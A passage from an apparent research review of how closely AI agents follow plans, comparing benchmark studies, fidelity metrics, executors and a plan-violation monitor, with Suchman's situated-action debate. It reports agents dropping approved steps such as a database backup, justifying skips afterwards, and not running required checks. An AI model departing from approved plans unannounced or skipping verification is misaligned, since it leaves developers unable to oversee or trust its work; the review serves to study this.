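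| Does order matter? | Yes, unless the agent explains the change | No, a separate check covers order |
| Do extra actions count against the agent? | They can, especially if unexplained | Only if they replace or block a planned step |
| What excuses a deviation? | An explicit reason and an unforeseen external cause | An explicit revision of the remaining plan |

The database example shows the differences. An agent that makes the backup after the migration could get a 3 from Oota and colleagues' judge because it completed all four steps, but Jia and colleagues' rubric rules out a 3 because the agent didn't explain the change of order. An agent that also deletes last month's backups could still get a 3 from Oota and colleagues' judge, while Jia and colleagues' rubric gives a reason to lower its score.

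If the agent finds the disk full, says so, and saves the backup to a second disk, it should do well under both standards. If it instead writes, "This is only a test copy, so I will skip the backup," it has explicitly revised its plan, and Oota and colleagues' judge would score the rest of the run against the shorter plan. The revision doesn't meet Jia and colleagues' standard for a 3, because nothing unforeseen happened.

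Neither rubric makes clear how to score every deviation that an agent doesn't mention. Jia and colleagues allow a middle score when the judge can easily infer the reason for a small deviation, so an agent can get partial credit for a change it never announced. Their rubric also doesn't specify that an explanation must come before the action, so an agent could migrate the database without the backup and justify skipping it afterwards.

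Scoring an agent against its current plan is the right way to find out whether it does what it currently says it will do. A developer who approved the original plan needs a score against that plan instead. If the agent openly drops the backup and then completes the other three steps, it has followed the revised plan perfectly but carried out only three of the four steps the developer approved. Reporting both scores takes little extra work and avoids confusion between them.

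### Plans as resources for action

Suchman (1985) argued in *Plans and Situated Actions*, which became a book in 1987, that departing from a plan is normal. Drawing on her work as an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto research center, she held that people act by responding to the situation in front of them, and that a plan is one of the resources they use. She was opposing a view common in AI at the time, that a plan works like a program that produces a person's behavior.

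Her best-known example is a canoeist who plans a route between the rocks before running some rapids. Once the canoe is in the water, getting through depends on skill in responding to the current. The plan is useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill. She also compares plans to maps, which help travelers without controlling where they go. *Planer og situert handling* (2023), a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, opens with the passage that makes this comparison.

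If this is right, deviating from a plan is not by itself a fault. An agent writes its plan before it has seen the config file or the state of the disk, so some steps will turn out to be unnecessary or impossible, and an agent that never deviated would be ignoring what it learned.

Suchman's argument also applies to how evaluators identify the plan. She writes that to describe purposeful action as following a plan "is just to say again that it is purposeful". An observer can nearly always construct a plan that fits what someone did. Fidelity is informative only if the plan existed beforehand and the actions could have failed to match it. Jia and colleagues therefore forbid their judge to fill in the plan from the trace.

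The cognitive scientists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* that plans were never supposed to be rigid sequences. A plan can be a strategy that selects each action based on current information, and a computer can represent such a strategy. On this view, the database agent should have written "if the disk is full, use the second disk", and an evaluator could then check whether it took the right branch. This works for problems the agent can foresee, but it doesn't help much with unforeseen ones, which are the cases Suchman had in mind.

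The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suchman wanted AI researchers to treat plans as products of action and resources for it. An editors' introduction to *Plans and Situated Actions* points out that she didn't deny that plans exist or tell researchers to abandon them.

Another reply is that her argument is about people, whereas software can make a plan literally control behavior, as the sequential executor described earlier partly does. Whether an agent should have to follow its plan is a separate question.

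Plan fidelity matters for oversight mainly because someone besides the agent often reads the plan. The preface to *Plans and Situated Actions* describes two ways of navigating the open sea. A European navigator charts a course, relates every move to it, and revises it before responding to anything unexpected. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and adjusts to wind and waves along the way. Both methods can reach land, but only the European one leaves a record that someone else could have checked in advance. A developer who approves an agent's plan relies on that kind of record, so it matters whether the agent announces its deviations, even if many of them are sensible.

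### Vague and constantly rewritten plans

Vague plans have an advantage under the scoring formulas, and using a model as the judge doesn't remove it. For example, the database agent might plan only to "update the database and check that it works". If it then runs the migration without a backup and runs the tests, a judge that followed either rubric could give it a 3.

Constantly rewriting the plan has a similar effect. Oota and colleagues tested a "predefined" mode, in which the agent can't change its initial plan, and a "sequential" mode, in which it may revise the remaining steps as it goes. They measured adherence as the share of still-needed steps that the agent completed. In sequential mode, adherence was 100% on ALFWorld for all three models, although the agents succeeded at only 55% to 66% of the tasks.

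The results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, are more striking:

| Model and mode | Planned steps completed | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, predefined | 30% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4, sequential | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6, predefined | 31% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6, sequential | 100% | 24% |

Adherence more than triples, while the share of bugs fixed barely rises for one model and falls for the other. Adherence probably rises because an agent in sequential mode can drop or replace a step it hasn't completed, and that step then no longer counts. An agent in predefined mode must keep every step it wrote, including those that turned out to be pointless. The sequential agents may have revised their plans for good reasons, but a score of 100% doesn't show how much of the original plan they kept.

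Jia and colleagues partly address the problem of vague plans by scoring plan quality separately, using a judge that is meant to mark down plans that lack detail. This judge was one of their least reliable. On the test traces, its kappa with human scores was 0.50 and its precision was 0.37. Before further tuning, it was also the least consistent of the six judges when it scored the same trace again. These figures are rough because only 14 of the 281 marked errors concerned plan quality.

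Simple counts would help more than another judge. An evaluator can report how many checkable steps the original plan had, how many times the agent revised it, and how many original steps the agent dropped without completing them. Without these counts, a reader can't distinguish an impressive 100% on a ten-step plan with no revisions from a nearly meaningless 100% on a three-step plan that the agent rewrote after every action.

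## How closely programming agents follow a plan they are given

Vague wording and constant rewriting of plans are less of a problem when a developer writes one plan and gives it to every agent. Liu and colleagues studied this case in agents that fix issues (reported bugs) in real software projects. They used SWE-agent, a harness that lets a language model search, edit and run a project's code. Its system prompt contains the standard plan described earlier: navigate, reproduce the bug, patch and validate.

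The team tested four models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, and Mistral's Devstral-small is a small model specialized in programming. Each worked on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers tried to exclude code that models had seen in training. The team ran every issue under eight versions of the plan, with three runs of the standard version to see how much the results varied by chance, for a total of 21,120 trajectories, or execution traces. The fidelity scores below come from an earlier version of the paper, which left out the repeats and counted 16,991 trajectories.

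### Four models under the standard plan

Each pair of scores in the table gives the average for runs that resolved the issue, then for runs that didn't. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's patch passes the benchmark's tests.

| Model | Phases covered (PPC) | Order (POC) | Free of extra phases (PPF) | Overall (PC) | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 64.8% |
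| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 39.4% |

Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase in the planned order and lost points only for doing more than the plan included. Its usual addition was running the project's existing tests, which accounts for the PPF of 0.80. GPT-5 mini often ran them too. Liu and colleagues consider these tests useful and call the standard plan incomplete for leaving them out.

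GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction and went straight from navigation to patching. Its coverage and order scores are equal, so it carried out the remaining phases in the right order.

DeepSeek-V3 often omitted a phase but almost never added one. It also sometimes wrote a reproduction test before looking through the code, which made its order score lower than its coverage score. DeepSeek-R1 had the same two faults and added more phases.

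Overall fidelity does not rank the models by ability. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-5 mini but resolved far fewer issues.

### What the agents did without a plan

To find out how much of this behavior came from the plan, the team deleted the plan from the system prompt. The agent then received only the issue and a general request to fix it.

Devstral-small mostly continued to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate in that order. GPT-5 mini also followed part of the standard plan but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

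Liu and colleagues infer that each model learns a habitual workflow in training and falls back on it when given no plan. An agent whose habits already match the plan can therefore score high on fidelity even if the plan doesn't influence it. Devstral-small had the best coverage of the four models, yet deleting the plan changed its behavior little. The DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely, but it changed their behavior more, since they mostly skipped reproduction and validation without it.

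All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. A plan can apparently help a model that follows it only loosely. Liu and colleagues suggest the plan keeps the model's reasoning focused and stops it from settling on a patch too early.

Each model also resolved some issues only when it had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Many of these results were due to chance. When the team kept only issues with the same outcome in all three standard runs, the counts fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively.

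Liu and colleagues read through such cases and found a common pattern. Under the standard plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then repeatedly failed to write a patch that passed it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen the fix in training.

### Plans with a phase removed

The researchers removed only the reproduction phase from the plan in one setting and only the validation phase in another, to test whether agents would skip a phase that the plan left out.

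Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests in some runs when the plan left out that phase. They did so less consistently than with no plan, so the shorter plan had some effect. Devstral-small's PPF fell to 0.53 in resolved runs. One extra phase lowers the score of a three-phase plan only to 0.75, so Devstral-small must often have added more than one kind of extra phase.

DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever reproduced the bug in this setting, but it also covered only about two-thirds of the three remaining phases. An agent gets that score if it navigates and patches without validating, as DeepSeek-V3 mostly did when it had no plan.

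All four models resolved fewer issues when the plan omitted reproduction. When the plan omitted validation, GPT-5 mini resolved far fewer issues, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on validation to catch and improve incorrect patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, resolved only slightly fewer. Devstral-small's drop was smaller than when the plan omitted reproduction.

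After the team filtered out issues with inconsistent outcomes, there were still a few that the agents resolved only when given the plan without validation: 19 for Devstral-small, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1 for DeepSeek-R1. The agents validated their patches in these runs anyway.

From these results, Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, but the evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is hard to use. Under the plan without reproduction, it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, which caused repeated errors and ended the runs early. The same problem affected 413 runs under a plan whose only change was a summary added at the end. Since this harmless addition had the same effect, the missing phase probably wasn't the cause.

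### Plans with a phase added or moved

In the next setting, the plan included running the project's existing tests before navigating and again after validating. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already tended to run these tests, and their success rates barely changed. But Devstral-small ran the early tests at its usual time, after navigating, instead of before. In resolved runs, it scored 0.96 for coverage but only 0.78 for order.

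DeepSeek-V3 followed this longer plan poorly and resolved fewer issues. Liu and colleagues think the long test output at the start led it to focus on setting up the test environment rather than finding the bug.

Adding a summary of the changes before submission made little difference to fidelity or success, except with DeepSeek-R1, which made malformed calls. The summary comes after the repair is finished, so it can't interfere.

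The team also tested a plan that put reproduction after patching. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and its order score in resolved runs fell from 0.99 to 0.75, the score for one phase out of place. DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from navigation to patching, as this plan required, but it had also done so with no plan, so it too may have been following its usual order rather than the plan.

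DeepSeek-V3 resolved 196 issues under the reordered plan, compared with 191 under the standard one. But on the issues with consistent outcomes, its success rate fell slightly, from 38.3% to 38%. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did moderately worse.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize effective workflows over the prescribed order. A simpler explanation, that agents prioritize familiar workflows, fits the results equally well. For Devstral-small, reproducing the bug before patching is both familiar and effective, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

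### Reminders every five steps

The plan makes up less of the context as a run goes on, so in the last setting the team reinserted the standard plan every five steps.

All four models resolved more issues with reminders, and the improvement remained among issues with consistent outcomes. Fidelity improved only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues describe fidelity as similar with and without reminders for the other three, although DeepSeek-R1's average in unresolved runs fell from 0.72 without reminders to 0.42 with them.

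If success rose while fidelity didn't, the reminders must have helped in a way that the phase scores don't measure. Liu and colleagues observed that the reminders brought agents back from distractions such as exploring unrelated directories. Reading irrelevant files still counts as navigation under the phase labels, so it doesn't change an agent's score.

Long runs also seem unlikely to be the main reason agents depart from the plan. Devstral-small averaged 86 distinct actions per run and covered far more of the plan than DeepSeek-R1, which averaged only 14. Fidelity to the plan correlated very weakly with the size or complexity of a run, at most 0.2.

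### Fidelity and success

Liu and colleagues compared fidelity in resolved and unresolved runs using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other.

| Model | Overall fidelity, resolved / unresolved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.285 |

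Resolved runs followed the plan significantly more closely than unresolved runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, resolved runs followed the plan less closely, but that difference was not significant either.

Even the significant differences are small, and they don't show that following the plan caused the success. For example, an agent that gets stuck before it has a patch to test will both fail and miss the validation phase. The experiments that removed the plan or added reminders are better evidence of causation, but they show that giving an agent a plan helps, not that following it more closely does.

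Liu and colleagues explain GPT-5 mini's result by its habit of adapting to the problem. When the issue description already gives away where the bug is, it skips reproduction and patches directly, and on harder problems it follows the plan more closely. Its scores by difficulty only partly support this:

| GPT-5 mini's overall fidelity | Easy issues | Medium issues | Hard issues |
|---|---|---|---|
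| Resolved | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Unresolved | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Among the issues GPT-5 mini resolved, its fidelity was highest on the hard ones. Among those it failed to resolve, fidelity fell as difficulty rose. The model may take shortcuts when it sees the answer and work through more of the plan when it doesn't, but get stuck before the later phases on the hardest problems. This would also explain its high fidelity on the easy issues it failed to resolve, which it presumably did not find easy.

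### A signal and not a target

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal about how an agent works, not as a quantity to maximize. Several of their results support this. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on issues it went on to resolve. Running existing tests lowered an agent's compliance score even though it was good practice. Some agents failed because they attempted a planned phase they couldn't do well, and would have done better to skip it.

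Fidelity to a plan can help show how an agent arrived at a correct patch. If the agent patched a difficult bug after barely looking at the code, and never tested the result, it may have remembered the fix from training. High fidelity is less informative, because the agent may have learned the standard workflow from similar tasks. Running the agent with a changed plan, as Liu and colleagues did, helps distinguish instruction-following from habit.

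Their argument applies best to a generic procedure whose only purpose is to produce a working patch. It doesn't extend to a step that someone made a condition of approval, such as the backup before a database migration.

### How far the results reach

SWE-agent's developers wrote the plan, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would follow a plan it had written itself for a particular bug. The standard plan is also so common in programming that it probably appeared many times in the models' training data, which makes it unusually hard to tell whether an agent is following the plan it was given or repeating what it learned in training.

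Liu and colleagues propose four causes, which are partly conjecture: crowded contexts, memorized benchmark solutions, training that rewards short-term results, and workflows that models learn in fine-tuning. The runs without a plan support learned workflows as a cause fairly directly, but the team did not inspect or vary any model's training.

Chance also has a large effect. Across three runs with the same plan, the outcome changed for about a fifth of GPT-5 mini's issues and more than 40% of DeepSeek-R1's. Small differences in results between plans therefore mean little unless they persist across repeated runs. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave an agent eight different sets of repair instructions, and at least one of the eight led to a correct patch on 305 of 500 issues. No single procedure they tested resolved as many, but eight attempts would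 resolve more issues than one even with identical instructions.

The SWE-bench Pro comparison is the weakest part of the study. The four models resolved few of its 266 Python issues, so the team kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan. Fidelity averaged 13% lower on these than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents tended to give up on reproduction early and to check patches with existing tests instead of new ones. The DeepSeek models spent much of their effort alternating between navigation and patching without reaching validation.

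Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the issues being harder and less familiar from training, but a sample of 31 issues is too small to separate those two causes. The sample also favors the standard plan in any comparison of success rates, because it includes only issues that some model had already resolved under that plan.

### Later results on stronger models

The four models are small or now have stronger successors. The same group later studied a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026). They built a program that monitors SWE-agent as it works and intervenes when it detects a problem. The program counts a plan violation when an agent patches before finding the relevant code, finishes without a patch, or submits without validating. It does not count skipping reproduction as a violation.

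| Model | Issues resolved without the monitor, Verified / Pro | Monitored runs with a plan violation, Verified / Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% / 21.8% | 28.2% / 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% / 13.2% | 7.7% / 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.2% / 52.5% | 6.2% / 1.9% |

MiniMax-M2.5 rarely violated the plan on either benchmark, so harder issues don't necessarily lead to the high violation rates seen on SWE-bench Pro. The figures include violations that the monitor blocked and the agent then corrected. As in the earlier study, runs that resolved the issue scored higher on fidelity than those that didn't. The paper includes no runs without a plan, so it doesn't show whether MiniMax-M2.5 follows instructions better or would have behaved the same way without them.

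In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded how often strong models wrote new test files on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified under a prompt that only briefly recommended testing. They then changed the prompt to ask for new tests or forbid them.

| Model | New instruction | Runs with a new test file, before → after | Change in issues resolved |
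|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write at least one | 2.4% → 95.6% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write at least one | 62.0% → 97.8% | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% → 30.2% | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% → 14.6% | −9 |

The habits differ greatly between models, but a direct instruction can largely override them. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file by default and nearly always did when asked. Telling a model not to write test files worked less well, and Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote them in 30% of runs. An explicit ban is a stricter test than the shortened plans Liu and colleagues used, which left out a phase without forbidding it.

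None of the changes in the share of issues resolved was statistically significant, although Kimi K2 Thinking's share could still have fallen by several percentage points. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of issues while writing almost no test files, so a missing test phase is weak evidence that a strong model's patch is wrong. GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in other ways, such as by running the project's own tests.

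Agents' compliance with instructions in everyday projects is more mixed. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that developers keep in their projects for Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against the agents' code changes. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the rest some of the time. Average compliance was 63.6% for instructions about how to write the code and 49.2% for instructions about testing.

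One would expect an all-or-nothing pattern if agents mostly follow instructions that match their habits, but Voria and colleagues had no runs without the instructions for comparison. The evidence for each instruction is also limited, because half of the instructions applied to three or fewer code changes, and only 71% of the scripts in a sample the team checked by hand tested the instruction correctly.

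These files are not plans, and the method cannot detect steps that leave no trace in the code, such as running a style checker. *AgentLens* (2026) covers some of those steps by reviewing the agents' runs. In at least 10 of 32 reviews, the agent did not carry out the required checks properly, for example by running only some of the tests the instructions called for.

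## How closely agents follow plans they write themselves

Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same general procedure. Oota and colleagues instead tested agents that wrote their own plans, which might be easier to follow because an agent can fit its plan to the task. On three of the four benchmarks, agents carried out their plans in full and in order less than half the time.

The benchmarks were ALFWorld (134 household tasks), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) and WebArena (204 tasks on sites such as GitLab and Reddit). The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest now available. Each model worked under three conditions:

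- **No plan:** the model works in an ordinary ReAct loop.
- **Plan in context:** the model writes a plan, which goes into the context of the same loop.
- **Executor:** software built for that type of plan hands out the work.

Before writing a plan, the model picks one of four types. A predefined plan is fixed, while a sequential plan can change as the agent works. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and then into smaller pieces. A search plan sets out alternative ways to do the whole task.

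### How often agents kept to the plan

The table shows how often agents with the plan in context carried out every checkable step in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

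The paper gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma-4's 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, its text gives rates of 65.6% to 69.1% and average plan lengths of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but its table gives 42.2% to 67.9% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps.

The second discrepancy affects the interpretation, because the text explains the WebArena exception by its short plans. If the table is right, WebArena plans were about as long as Mind2Web plans or longer, so length can't explain the difference. Even among plans of four or five steps, agents kept 59% to 69% on WebArena and 25% to 39% on Mind2Web. The verifier uses different matching rules for each benchmark, and people checked its judgments only on ALFWorld, so the gap could come from the rules as well as the agents.

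A low rate also doesn't always mean that an agent broke a commitment. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans on ALFWorld were sequential, which by definition lets the agent change later steps, but the verifier compares the run with the plan as first written. However, agents didn't do much better with predefined plans, which rule out changes. DeepSeek-V4 kept 29.0% of these on Mind2Web and 29.6% on SWE-bench.

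### Longer and more complicated plans

Agents kept short plans far more often than long ones. Each range in this table covers the three models.

| Benchmark | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
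| WebArena | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Some of the groups with long plans are very small, so their exact figures mean little.

Agents keep longer plans less often partly because every extra step is another chance to fail. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 kept 31.5% of its plans of four or five steps, which is consistent with a 77% chance of keeping each step. At that rate it would keep about 19% of plans with six or seven steps and 10% of plans with eight to ten. The actual figures were 17.9% and 8.6%, so agents on Mind2Web don't seem to get worse at individual steps as plans get longer.

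The decline on ALFWorld is too steep for this explanation. Gemma-4 followed 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps, so it should have followed about 36% of those with six or seven, but it followed only 4.8%. The agent probably wrote longer plans for harder tasks, and it could use up its limit of 24 actions per task before reaching the last steps.

Plan type matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of length. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 56.6% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.1 steps, and 14.5% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 9.8. It kept only 29.0% of its predefined plans, even though they averaged just 4.7 steps, so length alone doesn't explain the differences. On SWE-bench, both models with results broken down by plan type kept predefined plans more often than sequential ones.

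Agents followed almost none of their search plans. This is unsurprising because a search plan lists alternative places to look. Once an agent finds a tomato in the fridge, it has no reason to carry out the steps for finding one on the countertop.

### Keeping the plan and succeeding at the task

Agents often completed tasks without following their plans. With the plan in context, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks but followed its plan in only 27.4% of runs, so at least two-fifths of its successes came from runs that departed from the plan. For Qwen3.6, the share was more than half.

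On Mind2Web, by contrast, DeepSeek-V4 kept its plan in 44.6% of runs but completed only 3.8% of tasks, so more than 90% of the runs that kept the plan must have failed. These shares are approximate because the verifier excludes runs it can't score.

### Four executors

An executor turns the plan's structure into a program. Oota and colleagues built one for each type of plan:

- The predefined executor gets a list of two to eight steps from the model and hands them back one at a time, without replanning.
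- The sequential executor works the same way, but with replanning after each step.
- The hierarchical executor has the model divide the task into two to four subgoals and divide those further where necessary, up to three levels deep. Separate calls to the model then carry out the smallest pieces.
- The search executor has the model write up to four different plans and tries each from a freshly reset environment. A model judge scores the attempts against a checklist based on the task description, and the executor keeps the best one.

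These programs control which step the model receives, but they don't force the model to follow it. For ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the prompts in the predefined, hierarchical and search executors describe the current step or plan as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instruct the model to ignore it if it doesn't fit what the task requires.

Oota and colleagues didn't run their verifier on these runs because the executor's own records show that it issued the steps in order. Those records confirm only that the software gave the model the right instructions. If the model receives "back up the database" and runs the migration instead, the records still show the right order.

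### Completing steps and finishing plans

For the executors, Oota and colleagues measured how many planned steps the agent completed. The ranges for ALFWorld again cover the three models.

| Executor | Steps completed | Plans finished | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 86–93% | 54–73% | 52–56% |
| Sequential | 100% | 100% | 55–66% |
| Hierarchical | 79–85% | 30–41% | 60–84% |
| Search | Nearly 100% | 98–100% | 50–92% |

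The predefined executor gives the most informative figures because its plans can't change. Agents completed most steps but left between a quarter and almost half of the plans unfinished. On the other benchmarks, they finished far fewer predefined plans, 3% to 9% on Mind2Web and 1% on SWE-bench.

DeepSeek-V4 nevertheless fixed 37% of the SWE-bench bugs with this executor, so nearly all of its fixes came from unfinished plans. Some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary. For example, the planner's prompt suggests checking for other places that call the faulty code, and a patch can pass the benchmark's tests without that check.

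The sequential executor's 100% is weak evidence of fidelity, because steps that the agent drops or replaces no longer count. The figure for search is no more useful. Each "step" there is an entire candidate plan, so the figure shows only that the software tried nearly all the candidates.

### How much the executors improved success

The executors helped mainly by raising task success. The table's last column gives the result for the best of the four executors for each model and benchmark.

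| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in context | Predefined executor | Best executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 5.2% (search) |
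| Mind2Web, Gemma-4 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% (predefined) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 57.7% (search) |
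| WebArena, Gemma-4 | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

Writing a plan and putting it in the context changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in all twelve rows, raising it in six and lowering it in six. The best executor beat the plan in context in every row, sometimes by a huge margin, and its advantage tended to grow with task length.

### Whether faithful execution explains the gains

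Oota and colleagues attribute the largest gains to executing the plan through a matching program. These programs helped, but there is only weak evidence that they did so by making agents follow their plans more closely.

The predefined executor comes closest to carrying out the plan as written. For DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, it raised success by at most eight points over having the plan in context, and it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success by ten points on WebArena. Gemma-4 gained far more, including 36 points on ALFWorld, but it had done very badly there in the ordinary loop, so it may just have needed the work broken into smaller pieces.

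Search gets several attempts at each task, which is an advantage even if no attempt follows its plan. To measure this advantage, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose the best run. DeepSeek-V4 reached 52.6% on ALFWorld this way, compared with 91.8% with search. Search also did much better on WebArena, but the repeated runs did slightly better on SWE-bench, and the results were close on Mind2Web.

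Repeated attempts therefore don't explain the whole advantage of search. However, the candidate plans in search have to differ, for example in where they look for an object. Four agents that search different rooms will probably find the object more often than one agent that searches the same room three times, even if none of them follows its plan closely. On WebArena, search also made nearly four attempts on average, against three for the comparison. A perfect judge choosing among DeepSeek-V4's three runs without a plan would have reached 59.4%, slightly more than search.

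Search also requires an environment that can be reset between attempts. A simulated kitchen is easy to reset, but an agent can't try four migrations on a live database and keep the best one.

The hierarchical executor makes only one attempt, so retries can't explain its gains. DeepSeek-V4 completed 84.0% of ALFWorld tasks with this executor but finished only 37.1% of its plans, so it left planned steps undone in more than half of its successes. The executor calls the model much more often than the ordinary loop does and gives each worker a small job. Oota and colleagues found that success didn't rise steadily with the number of calls or the amount of text generated, which suggests that extra computation alone didn't cause the gains. The smaller jobs could still have helped.

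A more direct test would run the verifier on the executors' traces and check whether more faithful runs succeed more often. Another would remove the permission to ignore a step and change nothing else. Without either test, the results show that the program's structure matters a lot, but not that it works because the executors follow the plan.

### Choosing a type of plan for each task

In the complete system, the model chooses a plan type and the software runs the matching executor. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, this did worse than using the best single type for every task. The models' choices also seemed to contain almost no information about individual tasks. Oota and colleagues shuffled the choices among tasks in ten of these combinations, keeping each model's overall preferences, and success didn't fall significantly in any of them.

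Most of the apparent benefit of matching the plan type to the task came from trying again. On ALFWorld, a perfect choice among the four executors would have solved 95.3% of the tasks for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 91.8% for search alone. But the 95.3% counts a task as solved if any of the four executors solved it, which gives the agent four attempts instead of one. When the team ran search three times on every task, at least one attempt succeeded on 97.8%. Across all four benchmarks, three attempts with the best executor came within three points of the perfect choice in whole-task success.

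Adding examples of tasks and suitable plan types to the prompt helped in most cases. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek-V4 rose from 65.6% to 81.2%. Oota and colleagues found that the examples rarely made the model better at distinguishing between tasks, so the model may mainly have learned which plan types work well in general.

### Plan quality and success

Plans that a model judge scored higher weren't much more likely to succeed. The judge rated ALFWorld plans by DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 without seeing what happened afterwards, using a 0-to-3 rubric adapted from Jia and colleagues. The correlation between a plan's score and success on the task never exceeded 0.181, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

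Even that figure may be due to chance. Of the 20 correlations, each based on 134 tasks, 11 were negative and only one was statistically significant by the usual standard. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result in 20.

Across plan types, higher average scores also did not always come with higher success rates. DeepSeek-V4's plans scored 2.84 when it ran them in the ordinary loop, and no group scored higher, but it completed only 48% of those tasks. Qwen3.6's search plans scored lowest, at 1.94, but had that model's highest success rate.

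Plan quality may still matter. Most scores were close to the maximum, so there was little variation to correlate with anything, and the judge may not be very reliable. ALFWorld plans are also easy to write, because nearly every task involves finding an object, perhaps heating or cleaning it, and putting it somewhere. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know where the object is, and a plan can't supply that information.

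### Web agents with good plans

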